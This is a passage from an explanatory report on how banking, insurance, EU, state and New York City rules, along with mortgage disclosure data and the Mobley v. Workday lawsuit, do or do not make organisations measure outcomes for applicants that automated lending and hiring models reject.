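Banks have had more specific guidance on checking their models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), told banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, a check called outcomes analysis. In one version, back-testing, a bank compares the model's predictions with the results from a past period that developers did not use to build the model.

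If the invented lender's model correctly predicted the 5% default rate among borrowers, it would pass a back-test, but the test would not include the 4,000 people the lender declined. The 2011 letter told banks that lacked the data for a test to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to inform senior management fully of them. Missing outcomes for 40% of applicants seem to count as such a lack of data, though the letter did not mention declined applicants.

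Three US bank regulators replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps outcomes analysis but weakens or drops much of the rest.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused models, including damage to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
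| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
| Role of the board | Ensure that model risk is within its tolerance | Not mentioned |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Failure to follow it | Supervisors used the guidance to assess banks | No supervisory criticism |

Under the narrower definition in the 2026 guidance, model risk from a wrongly declined loan includes the bank's lost profit on that loan but not the harm to the applicant, who may lose a home. The new size threshold also leaves out many more banks. The earlier version from the third regulator, the FDIC (2024), generally exempted only banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

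Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in an "unsafe or unsound practice". On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a rule defining that term. The definition they proposed in October 2025 focused on material harm to a bank's finances, which wrongful refusals would seldom cause.

The OCC also withdrew older advice that dealt more directly with applicants. Its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) warned about scoring models that might have a disparate impact, and about using a model without checking that it worked for the applicants being scored. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that bulletin on the day the new guidance came out.

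Generative AI and agents (AI systems that take actions themselves) fall outside SR 26-2. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, whose uses include credit decisions. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's board and senior managers "may" receive information on important uses, and internal reports may cover incidents, control exceptions and compensation for customers. The framework sets no requirements for banks, and the suggested items do not include a count of refusals.

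State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI in September 2026. Examiners do not have to use them.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, most systems that help decide on jobs, loans, life and health insurance, education or public benefits are classed as high-risk. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the system, called deployers, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor how the system works and tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's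 performance for as long as it is in use.

Under these rules, the logs of the invented lender's scoring model should cover all 10,000 applications in a quarter, including the 4,000 refused. They would not show who repaid, and six months is too short to see how most loans turn out. Providers must check the data used to build a system for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not require anyone to produce regular approval rates by group or to report to a board. Banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, so the information their directors receive depends largely on those rules.

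The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas affected. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cuatrecasas does not list the part of the Act containing the provider's duty to monitor performance as postponed. In practice that duty must wait too, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining these do not apply until December 2027. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

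One change in the amending regulation may help organisations sooner. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the change widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as the European Commission had proposed in 2025. Some organisations that wanted to compare groups but feared breaking data protection law may now be able to make those comparisons, though they are still not required to.

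### Colorado's law

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and, every year, to carry out an impact assessment and check that each high-risk system was not discriminating. An organisation that found discrimination would have had to tell the state's attorney general. Most organisations would probably have had to compare results between groups to comply.

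The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed it and put a narrower law in its place. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the annual impact assessments. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

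Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies must keep records and tell people about their use of such tools. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

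These rights address one of the problems with appeals, because people can object more easily when they know that software was involved. But they still rely on each person to notice an error. If the invented lender operated in Colorado and were not exempt, it could send a correct notice to all 600 people it declined in group B without anyone at the company calculating that group's approval rate.

### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

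In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the US states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Each state can issue the bulletin as its own, and about half had done so by 2025. The bulletin, which creates no new law, explains how regulators expect insurers to comply with existing laws against unfair practices when they use AI, including in deciding whom to insure and which claims to pay.

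Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for AI and make senior managers responsible for it. Those managers should answer to the board or one of its committees. Insurers should also test models for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. The bulletin is one of the few US documents that connect the testing of decisions about customers with the board, but it doesn't specify which figures the board should see or how insurers should measure discrimination. An insurer could meet the expectation with a paper on completed tests, much like the process reports that the FCA found at British insurers. State regulators can ask for the test results themselves, which gives insurers a reason to produce them.

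### The federal retreat from disparate impact

For many US organisations, the main legal reason to compare approval rates has been disparate-impact law. Federal agencies have been withdrawing from it since April 2025, when President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using it to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing whether hiring algorithms harm a group.

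In July 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 2026 changes at the CFPB and the EEOC, described earlier, extended this retreat to the lending regulation and the employee selection guidelines.

Rejected candidates can still sue for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Some states have meanwhile added their own requirements. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which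 preserves some evidence about the people those systems rejected.

The regulators' retreat still affects what boards are likely to see. A regulator can demand figures on everyone an organisation turned away, but a rejected applicant needs a lawyer and a court order to see them. As regulators withdraw, enforcement depends more on rejected applicants, who have the least information. Managers also have less reason to calculate an impact ratio if no examiner will ask for it.

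### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies whether or not a company's board asks about outcomes. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it gives them a high score, and uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. The calculation includes the people the tool rejected. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability.

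It also sets no minimum ratio. Under a similar law for lending, the invented lender could publish its second-quarter ratio of 0.64 and keep using the model, although a lawyer for the people it refused might use the published ratio against it.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers (95%) for whom the students found no audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An outsider can't tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law. An employer whose audit would look bad also has a reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered.

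The city's enforcement agency has the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).

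According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. As a result, applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study will leave out people the tools rejected unless it also covers applicants.

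The published audits made public some selection rates that employers and vendors would otherwise have kept private. They provide little information about hiring across the city, because the employers that published them had largely decided for themselves that they were required to.

### Mortgage data that include refusals

US mortgage lenders have much less choice about whether to disclose. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most must report every application they receive, including those they refuse. Since 1989, Congress has required them to include the applicant's race, sex and income. The records now also cover ethnicity, age and the reasons for a refusal. Because the figures are public, a lender's directors can compare its refusals by group even if managers never include the comparison in a board paper.

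Researchers have used the data for decades to study discrimination and have disagreed about what the gaps mean. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that lenders in the area refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants in 1990, compared with 10% of white applicants. They asked the lenders for 38 more facts about each applicant, such as credit history. Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) reported in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that a gap of about eight percentage points remained after they accounted for these facts.

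In 2021 the news organisation The Markup analysed more than two million applications from 2019 and found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The Markup could not have included them, because the CFPB removes them from the public data to protect applicants' privacy. The CFPB also removes the recommendations of the automated underwriting software that many lenders use to assess applications.

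In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the confidential data, including the scores and the software's recommendations. They found that differences in recorded risk explained most of the gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and they concluded that risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of it.

This is good evidence that lenders' staff now treat similar applicants of different races more alike than the public data suggest. It is weaker evidence that the software is fair, because adjusting for credit scores cannot reveal exclusion that works through those scores. The data also do not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

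The mortgage data nevertheless show far more than New York's audits. They cover nearly all sizeable lenders, use the same definitions throughout, and include applicants who withdrew or never completed their applications. The confidential data also record the software's recommendation separately from the lender's decision, so regulators can check whether the software recommended a refusal.

### Discovery in Mobley v. Workday

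Where no disclosure law applies, rejected applicants can try to obtain the figures by suing. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. A closely watched example in hiring is Mobley v. Workday, filed in California in February 2023. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that its recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 have joined him. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview.

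The court ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, so the plaintiffs could notify them and invite them to join. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court treated the use of one recommendation system as a common policy. The shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, whether or not each applicant would have got the job.

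That reasoning matters because a vendor has records that no single employer has. If the software gave older people slightly lower scores at each of a thousand employers, the difference might be too small for any one employer to detect but clear in the combined data. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* reports that Workday has processed more than 1.1 billion rejections since September 2020. The figure covers all rejections through Workday's platform, including those by people who ignored the software's recommendations.

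Workday tried to narrow the case in January 2026 by arguing that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to claim disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held, HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the rest of the case is decided, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she also allowed claims under California law to continue. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Workday objected to applying that law to people outside California who sought jobs elsewhere.

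The case has revealed little so far about how the software treated applicants. In July 2025 the court ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features, which helps establish whom the case covers. The rulings up to July 2026 concern who can sue and under which laws, and none decides whether the software disadvantages older people. To prove that it does, the plaintiffs need to know what share of applicants it recommended in each age group. Employers often do not ask candidates their age, so experts may have to estimate it, for example from graduation dates.

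Even if the plaintiffs obtain those figures, the public and the boards of Workday's customers may not see them. Courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive material confidential during discovery, and most civil cases settle before trial. Without waiting for the court, a customer's directors can ask their own managers how many candidates over 40 applied and how many got an interview.
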